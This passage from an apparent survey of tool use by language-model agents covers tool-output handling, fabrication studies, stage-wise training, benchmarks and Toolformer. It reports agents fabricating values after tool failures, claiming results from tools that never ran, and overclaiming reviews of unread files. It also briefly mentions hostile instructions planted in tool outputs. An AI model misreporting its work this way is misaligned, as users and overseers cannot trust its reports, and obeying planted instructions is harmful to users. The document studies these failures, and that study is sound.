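| Both checklists | 55.5 | 323,000 | 62.0 | 322,000 |

The general checklist doubled the small model's score with little extra input. The two lists together raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by about one point but quadrupled the input. Both models are now old, and these results suggest that stronger models need such reminders less.

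Fine-tuning can teach a model the same lessons, provided the training calls are correct. APIGen (2024) had language models write requests with matching calls, and kept only the pairs whose call passed a format check, ran successfully and returned a result that another model judged to fit the request. Cui and colleagues took examples from an APIGen dataset, generated a faulty version of each correct call and trained models on both. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score over five datasets from 64.7 to 73.4. They rejected direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, because a right call and a wrong one may differ by only a few tokens. In their tests, it lowered the probability of the right calls as well as the wrong ones.

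*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) breaks down the errors that remain after such training. On 200 BFCL tasks that need several parallel calls, a model trained on APIGen's data wrote unreadable output in 1% of cases and the wrong number of calls in 5.5%. In another 10%, it made the right number of calls, but at least one contained an error, usually a wrong value.

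## Response generation: using what the tools return

A tool's output can reach the user in two ways. With direct insertion, Qu and colleagues' term, the output replaces the tool call. Toolformer, TALM and ToolkenGPT used this method. With integration, the output goes back to the model, which then writes the answer.

Insertion works if the tool returns a single word that fits the sentence, but not with other outputs. If the model writes "It's" and then calls a weather tool, for example, the user could see any of these:

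```
Tool returns                    User sees
rainy                           It's rainy.
{"temp_c": 15, "wind": "NW"}    It's {"temp_c": 15, "wind": "NW"}.
503 Service Unavailable         It's 503 Service Unavailable.
```

With insertion, the model has already written its sentence when the tool's output arrives, so it can't adapt the wording, explain an error or use a weather forecast to decide whether the user needs an umbrella. Insertion's one advantage is that software copies the value exactly. With integration, the model generates every word of the answer, so it can leave out, alter or replace what the tool returned.

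### Outputs that are too long

Tool results also take up room in the context window. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that they took up the largest share of the context in real trajectories from systems such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A single run of a program's test suite can use 30,000 tokens, according to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026).

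Developers therefore shorten the outputs, and each method can lose something different. Suppose an assistant looks for the user's next hike and the calendar tool returns 60 events:

| Method | What the model receives | What it could lose here |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation (ToolLLaMA) | The output up to a length limit | The hike, if it comes after the cut |
| Filtering by a known schema (RestGPT) | A simplified output, based on documentation of the tool's output format | A change of meeting place, if it is in a field the filter drops |
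| Learned compression (RECOMP) | A shorter text from a model trained to keep the useful parts | The word "provisional" next to the date |
| Extraction code (ConAgents) | Whatever a function written by another model picks out | An event called "Walk up Mount Tamalpais", if the function searches for "hike" |
| Summaries of finished sub-tasks (COMPASS, Acon) | A short account of progress so far | The event's identifier, which a later call may need |

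RestGPT needs someone to document each tool's output in advance. ConAgents avoids this by writing a new function for each output, but a faulty function can drop the answer without warning.

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a real case in which a tool returned only 20 of the 4,772 documents that matched a search and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)". The agent had no way to know that there were more. In experiments, rewording such outputs to make clear what was missing reduced the rate of agents' unsupported claims about search coverage, totals and estimates by 62 to 92 percentage points. The new wording also included instructions on how to behave, so the extra information may not explain the whole reduction.

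Summaries are risky when a later call needs an exact value. The study of context compression found that ordinary prose and code survive heavy compression, but one changed character in a file path or identifier can make a later action fail. Another option is to clear old results. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) tests a version in which software keeps the three most recent results and replaces older ones with short placeholders, so the agent has to repeat a call if it needs an earlier result.

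The coding-agent paper describes a safer method, in which software saves the full output to a file and gives the model a shortened version with a hint about how to search the rest. The model can still get the missing information, but it has to detect that it needs more and make another call.

### When a result contradicts the model's own answer

A tool may return something that disagrees with the answer the model would have given without it. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, write this as

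$$f(q)\neq f(q;\mathcal{T})$$

where $f(q)$ is the model's answer to question $q$ from its weights and $f(q;\mathcal{T})$ is its answer using the tools $\mathcal{T}$. Either source may be out of date or wrong, and the model may have used the tool badly. Among seven models from 2024 and 2025, the two answers differed on 14.1% of questions for GPT-4o and on 83.2% for a small Llama model. With GPT-4o, the tool-based answer was right and the model's own answer wrong on 7.2% of questions, and the reverse was true on 2.7%. With QwQ, a reasoning model, the figures were 5.6% and 33.4%. Neither always following the tool nor always ignoring it would work for every model.

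Models mostly follow the tool's result, even when it is wrong. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) asked models 542 factual questions without tools, then asked them again with a tool result that was deliberately right or wrong. Four small open models followed a correct result in 86.0% to 93.1% of the cases where their own answer had been wrong. But when their own answer had been right and the tool was wrong, they kept their answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model kept its answer in 21%. Annotators read 120 answers that followed a wrong result and found none that mentioned the disagreement.

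Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found the same tendency in 14 newer models. They planted errors in the results of a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. For example, a search for Germany's chancellor might name Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The table shows how often the planted errors reached the final answer.

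| Tool | All questions | Questions the model got right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by a second model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The search figures may overstate how uncritically the models accepted tool results. Every search returned the same planted answer, so searching again could only confirm it, and a person might have accepted it too. The arithmetic results are harder to excuse, because the models solved 85.3% of those problems without a tool. Six of the models adopted wrong numbers 40.2% of the time when a tool returned them, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same numbers. The two setups also differed in other ways, such as whether the model could call tools.

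Larger models generally adopted fewer errors, but stronger models still adopt them. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted the planted answer about half the time. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found the opposite trend with a different tool, a neural network that classifies items such as linked research papers. Stronger language models copied its output more completely, even though they could have chosen better answers themselves.

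Models sometimes noticed a planted error and still gave the wrong answer. In the arithmetic runs where two Qwen models adopted a planted error, they mentioned a conflict in their written reasoning at least 87.9% of the time and wrote the correct value there at least 64.2% of the time. Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a planted error included a warning to the user.

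The text a tool returns can contain hostile instructions, such as a command in a web page to forward the user's emails. Systems therefore need to check tool outputs before the model acts on them.

### Models that overrule a correct result

Models can also make the opposite mistake and overrule a correct tool result. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied open models trained to run code while solving maths problems. In one case, the model's reasoning gave 18 and its code correctly returned 17, but it answered 18. In every combination of four models and four datasets, at least 15% of wrong answers came from overruling a correct code result.

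That figure is a share of the errors, so it doesn't show how often models ignore tools overall. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured this on 750 tasks that required a tool. Of 19 models, 17 ignored the result in 0.67% to 5.48% of tasks, while Llama-3.1-70B did so in 11.2% and Llama-3.1-8B in 30.4%. The mock tool returned a value that contradicted what a model had probably memorised, and the correct response was to use the tool's value. Yang and colleagues count that behaviour as a failure. A low rate of ignored results is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, because a model that repeated every result would never ignore one in Soni's test but would adopt every planted error in Yang's.

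Xu, Ji and colleagues' remedy uses the model's confidence in the code it wrote. For a block of $n$ tokens, the confidence is

$$C=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

where $p_i$ is the highest probability that the model gave to any token at position $i$. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, $C$ is about 0.62, lower than their ordinary average of 0.7, so a single uncertain token counts heavily. Above a set threshold, software tells the model to accept the result. Below it, software tells the model to reconsider its reasoning and code. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points across eight models. The score measures confidence in the code, however, so it can't reveal a fault in the program that runs it.

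Teaching models to resist wrong tool results often makes them distrust correct ones. When Varlamov and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on both correct and wrong results, it kept its own correct answers 41.8 percentage points more often but followed correct tools 27.6 points less often. Two other models improved without this loss. Yang and colleagues tested prompts on six models. A prompt to check conflicting results with more tool calls reduced how often the models adopted planted errors from 40.2% to 30.4% in arithmetic, but only from 75.4% to 70.0% in search. It did not lower accuracy when the tools were right.

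### Results the tool never returned

A tool can also return nothing useful, and the model may then make up a result. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. They made it call a tool that always failed, in 688 tasks such as looking up an account balance. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or declined for a false reason, such as claiming that it had no access to balances. Overall, 14.1% of responses were dishonest, but the rate depended heavily on what the tool returned:

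| Tool's status | Content returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Server error or timeout | 0.0% |
| OK | Output cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| OK | No data | 8.1% |
| OK | Needed field missing | 14.0% |
| OK | Value out of date or unavailable | 18.6% |
| OK | Garbled characters | 23.3% |
| OK | "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |

The highest fabrication rates need careful interpretation because Sethi and colleagues also counted answers that repeated the unusable content, such as "The current balance is #Zx!!". A user would recognise such an answer as faulty much more easily than one that gave an invented sum of money.

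Instructing the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering cut the overall rate of dishonest responses to 0.87%. Every tool in the test failed, so the result doesn't show whether the instruction would also make a model reject good data. Developers can avoid that risk by having tools return an error status when they fail, since the model never responded dishonestly under the same prompt when the status was an error.

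*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident made-up answer. Most of these began when the agent first received bad data and accepted it without retrying.

Models sometimes report a result from a tool that never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) found this in 0% to 42.5% of runs with wrong answers, depending on the model. The surrounding software was partly responsible. It did not stop generation after a call, so a model could write the call and a final answer together. The software then read the answer first and ended the run without making the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs in which the software made no tool call. The marker that pauses generation in OpenAI's gpt-oss format prevents this.

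Agents can also overstate how much they did with their tools. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

### Whether the evidence supports the answer

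Even a correct answer may not rest on what the tools returned. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, gave the same GPT-5.4 agent 100 hard questions with each of three commercial search services. The agent saw links with short extracts and could then open pages. Another model judged whether each extract or page contained enough information to answer the question correctly.

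| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions with supporting evidence before opening a page | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Questions with supporting evidence at any point | 33 | 24 | 19 |
| Wrong answers although the correct answer's text was visible | 57 | 56 | 53 |

With Firecrawl, the agent answered 26 questions correctly, but only 19 questions had a supporting document, so at least seven correct answers had no single document supporting them. The agent may have relied on knowledge in its weights or combined several documents, or the judging model may have missed some support. Brave's advantage in evidence came partly from longer extracts. Its results took up a median of 7,810 tokens per question, compared with 2,704 for Firecrawl.

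The last row uses a simple text search, so it includes cases where the right words appeared for an unrelated reason. But some cases were real misreadings. One question was about how many times the singer Blake Shelton won on a television show between 2015 and 2023. One extract listed the five relevant seasons, but others nearby repeated his lifetime total of nine, and the agent answered nine.

The agent also got different questions right with different services, even though the totals were similar. It answered 44 questions correctly with at least one service, but only 10 with all three. With 100 questions and one round of testing, the accuracy figures are too uncertain to show that the services are equally good.

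Citations let a reader check an answer against its sources, but Selvam and Ghosh note that search assistants can write fluent answers with incomplete citations. Checking whether each cited page supports its claim would expose an answer that the model took from its weights and attached to an unrelated link, but it would miss the planted errors in Yang and colleagues' search test, because the search results contained them.

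## Training and testing the stages separately or together

Planning, selection, calling and response can be separate components of a system, each with its own model, instructions and training data, or labels that a researcher applies afterwards to the output of a single model. The difference matters for training and testing, because a score for one stage means little if it is unclear where that stage ends.

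### A formal model without stages

In the formal model that Xu and colleagues give in their survey of long tasks, there are no stages. At each step $t$ the agent takes one action:

$$a_t\in(\mathcal{D}\times\mathcal{U})\cup\{\text{Finish}(y)\}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of tools, $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of possible arguments, and $\text{Finish}(y)$ ends the task with the answer $y$. An action is therefore either a tool together with its arguments or a final answer. The agent chooses it on the basis of the history so far (the request, its earlier actions and their results) and its memory, such as notes or a summary. A call returns feedback and may change the environment, and the history grows by one entry. The goal is to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

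$$R(q,\tau,y)-\lambda\,\text{Cost}(\tau)$$

$R$ is the reward for how well the trajectory $\tau$ and the answer $y$ meet the request $q$. The cost can include calls, delay, fees or risk, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Whether a request needs a tool depends partly on the penalty for using one. Suppose an agent answers a type of question correctly 90% of the time on its own and 98% of the time after a search, and a correct answer is worth 1. If each search has a penalty of 0.05, searching is worth 0.93 on average and answering directly is worth 0.90, so the agent should search. If the penalty is 0.10, searching is worth 0.88, so the agent should answer directly.

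The four stages reappear if the agent must write a plan into its memory before the first call, follow that plan, pick each tool before its arguments, and finish when the planned calls have returned. Writing the plan is then planning, choosing from $\mathcal{D}$ is selection, choosing from $\mathcal{U}$ is calling, and $\text{Finish}(y)$ is response generation.

Without those restrictions, the stages merge. A tool and its arguments form one action, so the reward doesn't distinguish a bad choice of tool from a bad argument. The agent can finish at any step, so deciding to stop is part of both planning and responding. Replanning isn't a separate step either, because the plan changes whenever a result leads the agent to a different next action.

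### A separate model for each stage

Some developers build the stages as separate parts. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners*, introduced α-UMi, which uses three fine-tuned copies of the open model LLaMA-2. The planner reads the request and the history, writes a short rationale, and decides whether to call a tool, write the answer or give up. The caller turns the rationale into a tool call, so it covers both selection and calling. The summariser writes the answer. The researchers argue that a small model lacks the capacity to learn all these skills well, and that developers can update one part without retraining the others.

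Shen and colleagues first fine-tuned one model on whole trajectories, then made the three copies and trained each on its own part of the work. They compared this method with one model that did everything and with three models trained on separate jobs from the start. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter versions. The first three columns come from ToolBench tasks whose tools appeared in training, and the last comes from the ToolAlpaca dataset.

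| System | Right decision to call, answer or give up | Tool matches the reference | Arguments match the reference | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 81.9 | 53.3 | 45.6 | 11 |
| Three models, separate from the start | 87.5 | 45.1 | 38.0 | 9 |
| α-UMi | 88.9 | 58.9 | 52.2 | 35 |

Training specialised models separately from the start improved planning but made the calls worse than those of the single model. Shen and colleagues think the specialised models lost their understanding of the whole task. So learning each skill seems to help with the others, even in a system that later assigns them to separate models.

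α-UMi also had advantages unrelated to the division of labour. Its three models have three times as many weights as the single one, and training took about 1.5 times as long. A single model with 13 billion parameters chose tools about as well as the 7-billion version of α-UMi (59.7 against 58.9), though it decided less well when to call.

The smaller α-UMi completed 70.9% of live ToolBench tasks, almost the same as GPT-4 with DFSDT's backtracking search (71.1%). Shen and colleagues report that it beat ToolLLaMA, a single fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, by 10.2 points. They give ToolLLaMA's average as 60.7%, but its six results in their table average 66.7%, so the lead is about 4 points.

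*Learning to Use Tools via Cooperative and Interactive Agents* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ConAgents, which divides the work differently. A grounding agent plans the next step and picks the tool, an execution agent writes code that calls it, and a review agent sends faulty plans or code back for revision. In the main experiment, all three are GPT-3.5 with different instructions, so the gains can't come from extra weights or training. In the table, "success" is the share of tasks completed, and "path" measures the overlap between the tools an agent called and those in a reference solution.

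| Method (all with GPT-3.5) | Film database: success | Film database: path | ToolBench: success | ToolBench: path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 40.0 | 71.2 | 39.4 | 65.0 |
| α-UMi's three roles | 62.0 | 70.2 | 67.6 | 78.4 |
| DFSDT | 68.0 | 76.8 | 66.4 | 86.4 |
| DFSDT, up to three attempts | 71.0 | 78.1 | 68.8 | 87.5 |
| ConAgents | 79.0 | 82.0 | 72.2 | 83.3 |

Reviewing takes extra model runs, so the fairest comparison is with the row that allows three attempts. ConAgents scored 8 points higher than that row on the film database and about 3 points higher on ToolBench. The methods rank differently on path scores. On ToolBench, DFSDT followed the reference path more closely than ConAgents but completed fewer tasks.

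*Factored Agents* (Roth, Hidey and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate model only for formatting. GPT-4o plans and describes each call in an ordinary sentence, and a small fine-tuned model turns the sentence into JSON. In simulated customer service for a shop, a formatting model with 4 billion parameters raised the success rate from 37% to 45%. On the airline version, the same model lowered the rate from 29% to 25%, while one three times as large raised it to 31%. The baseline was GPT-4o prompted to write JSON, so the experiment doesn't show a gain over GPT-4o's built-in tool calling, which is how the model is ordinarily used. The benefit has probably shrunk since, because current models write few malformed calls.

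### One model trained on the whole task

Reinforcement learning can instead train a single model on complete trajectories. In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the model alternates between reasoning and searching until it answers or reaches a limit. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for good queries or sensible plans. In Xu and colleagues' terms, this is the objective with $\lambda$ set to zero.

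The models learned to search usefully from this signal alone. Across seven question-answering datasets, Jin and colleagues report average gains over retrieval baselines of 41% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% for a 3-billion-parameter model. These are relative gains, so a score of 30 that improves by 41% becomes about 42.

*ReTool* (2025) applies the same approach to code. It fine-tunes a model on examples of code use, then runs reinforcement learning with a code interpreter in the loop. During the second phase, responses became about 40% shorter, and the model called the interpreter earlier and began to correct its own code. *SimpleTIR* (2025) skips the fine-tuning on examples. Training over many turns easily becomes unstable, so it discards trajectories with a "void turn", in which the model produces neither complete code nor an answer. This worked on maths problems with at most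 ten turns, but the paper notes that the filter may not suit other tasks.

If an agent makes ten calls and gets the wrong answer, a single reward at the end doesn't identify the bad call. Xu and colleagues describe newer methods that assign rewards to individual turns or use tree search to judge intermediate steps, which brings back some of the detail that separate stages provide. None of the experiments above compares a jointly trained model with separate planner and caller models of the same total size, so they don't show which design works better.

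### Why training ignores the returned tokens

Developers usually leave returned tokens out of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. A simplified form for reinforcement learning is

$$L=-\frac{\sum_i I_i\,A_i\log p_i}{\sum_i I_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, and $A_i$ is positive if the trajectory did better than expected and negative if it did worse. The mask $I_i$ is 1 for the model's own tokens and 0 for returned tokens.

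Suppose a trajectory contains 50 tokens of reasoning, query and answer, and 250 tokens of search results. Without the mask, rewarding a correct answer would make all 300 tokens more likely, so most of the update would train the model to reproduce the search results. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to query databases, adds that training without the mask would reward memorising particular rows. The masked tokens stay in the context, so the model can still read them.

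*Tool-Star* (2025) tested the mask by removing it while training a 3-billion-parameter model to use several tools. The reward quickly collapsed to −1.

The case for masking is weaker in the fine-tuning that often comes first. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, fine-tuned two Qwen models on 50,000 records of work in a computer terminal. One version learned to predict only the agent's commands, and the other also learned to predict the terminal's output. The versions scored similarly after fine-tuning. Both then went through the same reinforcement learning, with the output masked, and were tested on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0:

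| Fine-tuning target | 4B model: one attempt | 4B model: any of 16 attempts | 8B model: one attempt | 8B model: any of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands only | 5.6% | 18.0% | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| Commands and output | 7.2% | 19.1% | 11.0% | 27.0% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that predicting the output preserves a model's knowledge of what a command will do, which leaves it more options to explore later. Some of the differences are about as large as the margin of error. They also tried ECHO, which adds a small, separate term for predicting output during reinforcement learning, and training remained stable. The danger seems to come from rewarding returned tokens as if the model had chosen them.

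### Tests of single stages and of whole tasks

API-Bank, a benchmark from 2023, tests planning, calling and response generation. T-Eval, from 2024, divides tool use into six abilities: planning, reasoning, retrieval, understanding, instruction following and review. Such tests can show which skill a model lacks. But a test that supplies a correct plan doesn't measure how well the model calls tools after making its own, possibly faulty, plan.

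Whole-task tests score the outcome. ToolBench's pass rate is the share of tasks that an agent completes, as judged by ChatGPT using written criteria. Qu and colleagues list it as a measure of planning, although it also depends on the other three stages. ChatGPT can misjudge a run, since a fluent answer may look complete when it isn't. The live services behind ToolBench also break, so an agent's score can change from week to week. Shen and colleagues therefore also compared each step with a stored reference. Those references came from successful ChatGPT runs, so a different valid route could count as an error. StableToolBench, from 2024, makes the services more predictable by using stored responses and simulators.

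Ratings of dialogue quality can also differ from task success. *ToolTurns* (2026) ranked nine models over 2,620 dialogues each. The ranking by a dialogue-quality rubric correlated only weakly (0.23) with the ranking by task success, while rankings by two definitions of task success agreed almost perfectly (0.97).

Other benchmarks let software check the final state of a simulated system, such as whether the right order is cancelled in a shop's database. This needs no judge, but it can miss how the agent reached that state. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, found that the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard does not penalize extra calls. A model that asks permission before deleting or paying fails the turn, because the scripted user never replies. In 322 of the 734 reference turns in the main category, the reference solution itself takes a destructive action without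 confirmation. Their scorer replays old runs and also reports duplicate changes and destructive calls that nobody requested.

τ-bench combines a final-state check with a simulated customer and a set of company rules, and it measures consistency. Its pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all $k$ attempts at a task. The more common pass@k is the chance of at least one success, which is what the 16-attempt columns above show. In the shop tests by Roth and colleagues, the GPT-4o baseline succeeded 37% of the time on one attempt and 14% of the time on all four. If every task had the same 37% chance, the second figure would be 0.37⁴, or about 2%. The agent must therefore solve some tasks fairly reliably and others almost never.

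### How errors build up

Suppose a task needs ten decisions and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. The chance that all ten are right is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

Now suppose the agent notices 80% of its errors and retries once, with the same 95% chance of success. Each decision then ends up right with probability

$$0.95+0.05\times0.8\times0.95=0.988$$

and all ten are right with probability $0.988^{10}$, or about 0.89. The effect of length is severe in both cases:

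| Decisions | No retries | 80% of errors noticed and retried once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 94% |
| 10 | 60% | 89% |
| 30 | 21% | 70% |
| 60 | 5% | 48% |

This arithmetic assumes that every decision must be right, that errors are independent, and that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. Real tasks break these assumptions in ways that can raise or lower the success rate. If an agent is perfect on half of its tasks and 90% accurate per decision on the other half, its average accuracy per decision is still 95%, but it gets all ten decisions right on 67% of tasks, because its errors cluster in the hard ones. The τ-bench figures suggest such clustering.

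Retries are often less useful than the calculation assumes. In 2,530 task runs with models of different sizes, *Herding CATs* (2026) found that models with higher first-attempt success also tended to gain more from retries (a correlation of about 0.5). If only half of the retries succeed, the success rate over ten decisions falls from 89% to 74%. The calculation also assumes that 80% of errors are noticed, which is optimistic when many of them are wrong values.

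Rezaeian and colleagues measured how often agents recover from invalid calls, which are the easiest errors to notice. They split the success rate into two parts:

$$P(\text{success})=q\,s+(1-q)\,r$$

Here $q$ is the share of runs in which every call is valid, $s$ is the success rate in those runs, and $r$ is the success rate in the rest. When Llama 4 Maverick followed an unchecked plan on the Berkeley tasks, every call was valid in only 10 of 200 runs. All 10 succeeded, and so did 138 of the other 190, for an overall success rate of 74%. Thus 93% of the successes came in runs with an invalid call.

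Other setups gave very different recovery rates. GPT-5.4 without a plan recovered in none of the 61 Berkeley runs that contained an invalid call, but in 27% of such runs on ToolSandbox. To estimate how errors build up, developers therefore have to measure the recovery rate for their own agent and tools.

### Whether stage scores predict success

A model can score well on single calls and much worse on longer tasks. In *Reasoning through Exploration*, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 84.9% on the Berkeley leaderboard's single-turn tasks and 56.3% on its multi-turn tasks. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) uses ACEBench, which reports accuracy by step and by turn. A turn counts as correct only if every call in it is correct, so small error rates per step add up.

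The most direct evidence comes from *TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with working scientific tools. Its 403 tasks require weather archives, satellite images, maps, and simulators of crops, buildings and traffic, and the reference solutions average about 60 steps. *TerraBench* compares each model's process with the reference solution and checks whether its final numbers fall within a permitted margin of error. The models below date from 2025 and the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

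| Model | Tool choice | Arguments | Order | Combined tool-use score | Answers within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.4 | 52.3 | 61.0 | 59.2 | 22.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3 | 51.3 | 46.8 | 48.1 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 45.0 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.6 | 46.9 | 42.1 | 44.9 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.9 | 54.1 | 33.0 | 41.1 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.5 | 50.9 | 24.0 | 36.2 | 6.3 |

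Nguyen and colleagues also correlated the process scores with a version of the answer score that gives partial credit for near misses. The correlation was 0.36 for both tool choice and order, and 0.19 for arguments. Based on the squared correlations, tool choice and order each account for about 13% of the variation in the answer score, and arguments for about 4%.

The combined score is more useful for comparing models. Across the six models in the table, it correlates at about 0.85 with the partial-credit answer score, though six models is a small sample. However, GPT-5.4 had the best argument score but the second-worst answers, and GPT-5.5 gave better answers than Claude Haiku 4.5 despite a lower tool-use score. One likely reason is that the process scores average over many steps, so a single wrong location or date can make the final number wrong while barely changing the average. The process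 scores also penalise a model that reaches the right number by a different route.

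## Comparing a model with and without tools

To measure how much tools contribute to an agent's benchmark score, researchers give the same model the same questions with and without tools and compare the scores. The run without tools, called the tool-free baseline, is needed because the model might have answered many of the questions without them. Researchers also need to count the tokens each run uses, since a gain of one point may not justify using ten times as many.

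Turning tools on lengthens the prompt, requires the model to follow a call format, lets it make calls instead of reasoning, and gives it new information. Any of these changes can raise or lower the score, so the best experiments use more than one baseline. Toolformer was an early paper to do this.

### How Toolformer learned to call tools

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) taught GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use five tools: a calculator, a calendar that returns today's date, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator into English and a question-answering system. People wrote only a few example calls for each tool, and GPT-J generated the rest of the training data from ordinary web text.

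GPT-J receives a passage and a prompt that contains the example calls and instructions to add calls to the passage. At each position, software reads the probability that GPT-J would start a call there. The software normally keeps up to five positions where that probability exceeds 5%, and GPT-J samples up to five calls for each.

**Execution.** Software runs every call and stores the result as text.

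**Filtering.** A call survives only if its result makes the following text easier for GPT-J to predict. If the call sits just before token $x_i$, the loss over the next five tokens is

$$L(z)=-\sum_{t=0}^{4} w_t\,\log p(x_{i+t}\mid z,\,x_1,\dots,x_{i+t-1})$$

where $z$ is extra text that GPT-J reads before the passage, and the weights $w_t$ fall from 1/3 for the first token to 1/15 for the fifth. The filter keeps the call if

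$$\min\{L(\text{nothing}),\,L(\text{call})\}-L(\text{call and result})\;\geq\;\tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ is usually 1.0, but 0.5 for the calculator and the translator, which produced few useful calls.

Suppose a passage reads "400 of the 1,400 people (or 29%) passed", and GPT-J proposes dividing 400 by 1,400 just before "29". Suppose also that the call changes only the probability of "29", which is one token. With invented probabilities, the token adds this much to the loss:

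| What GPT-J reads first | Probability of "29" | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 1.30 |
| The call without its result | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| The call and its result, 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.07 |

The result lowers the loss by about 1.1 compared with the better of the other two rows, so the filter keeps the call. If GPT-J had already given "29" a probability of 0.4, the reduction would be only 0.23 and the filter would drop the call. The filter therefore tends to keep calls that supply something GPT-J could not predict.

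This method is a rough test of usefulness. For a passage containing the phrase "fast train to success", a search returned irrelevant facts about a rock song but still scored 0.92, just under the usual threshold. The method also needs a lot of text, since more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

Schick and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-J on the passages with the surviving calls inserted. In their examples of the finished model running, the call stays in the text and the model writes the next words itself, so a calculator result of 0.29 can become "29%" in the sentence. Qu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues instead describe the result as replacing the call.

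### Toolformer's controls and results

Schick and colleagues compared Toolformer with three baselines of the same size: plain GPT-J, GPT-J fine-tuned on the same passages without any calls, and Toolformer with calls disabled by setting the probability of opening a call to zero. The last baseline has the same weights as Toolformer, so comparing the two separates the effect of making calls from the effect of the training.

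In the runs with tools, the model could make only one call per input, to stop it from calling endlessly. It started a call whenever the opening marker was among its ten most likely next tokens, which made it call a tool for nearly every question in several tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Test | Plain GPT-J | Toolformer, calls disabled | Toolformer | GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) |
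|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts: SQuAD | 17.8 | 22.1 | 33.8 | 26.8 |
| Facts: Google-RE | 4.9 | 6.3 | 11.5 | 7.0 |
| Facts: T-REx | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Mathematics: ASDiv | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Mathematics: SVAMP | 5.2 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| Mathematics: MAWPS | 9.9 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
| Questions: WebQuestions | 18.5 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
| Questions: Natural Questions | 12.8 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 |
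| Questions: TriviaQA | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| Translation: MLQA, average of six languages | 11.3 | 10.2 | 11.1 | 4.0 |
| Dates: TempLAMA | 13.7 | 12.7 | 16.3 | 15.5 |
| Dates: Dateset | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |

The fact tests are subsets of LAMA, in which a model completes a statement with a missing fact. Toolformer beat the best baseline of its own size, which was always Toolformer with calls disabled, by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 points. It sent 98.1% of the statements to the question-answering system, another language model with its own access to documents. The result shows that GPT-J learned to pass questions to a better-informed system.

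Toolformer used the calculator for 97.9% of math problems and scored 23 to 29 points higher than the same model with calls disabled. Even with calls disabled, the model beat plain GPT-J by up to 7.3 points. Schick and colleagues suspect that the calculator results in the training text had improved the model's own arithmetic. Comparing Toolformer only with plain GPT-J would have overstated the gain from using the calculator.

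For the question-answering tests, Schick and colleagues switched off the question-answering system because its developers had trained it on Natural Questions. Toolformer used Wikipedia search instead and gained 2 to 7 points, but still scored lower than GPT-3. The search engine often returned poor matches, and the model couldn't rephrase its query because it was limited to one call.

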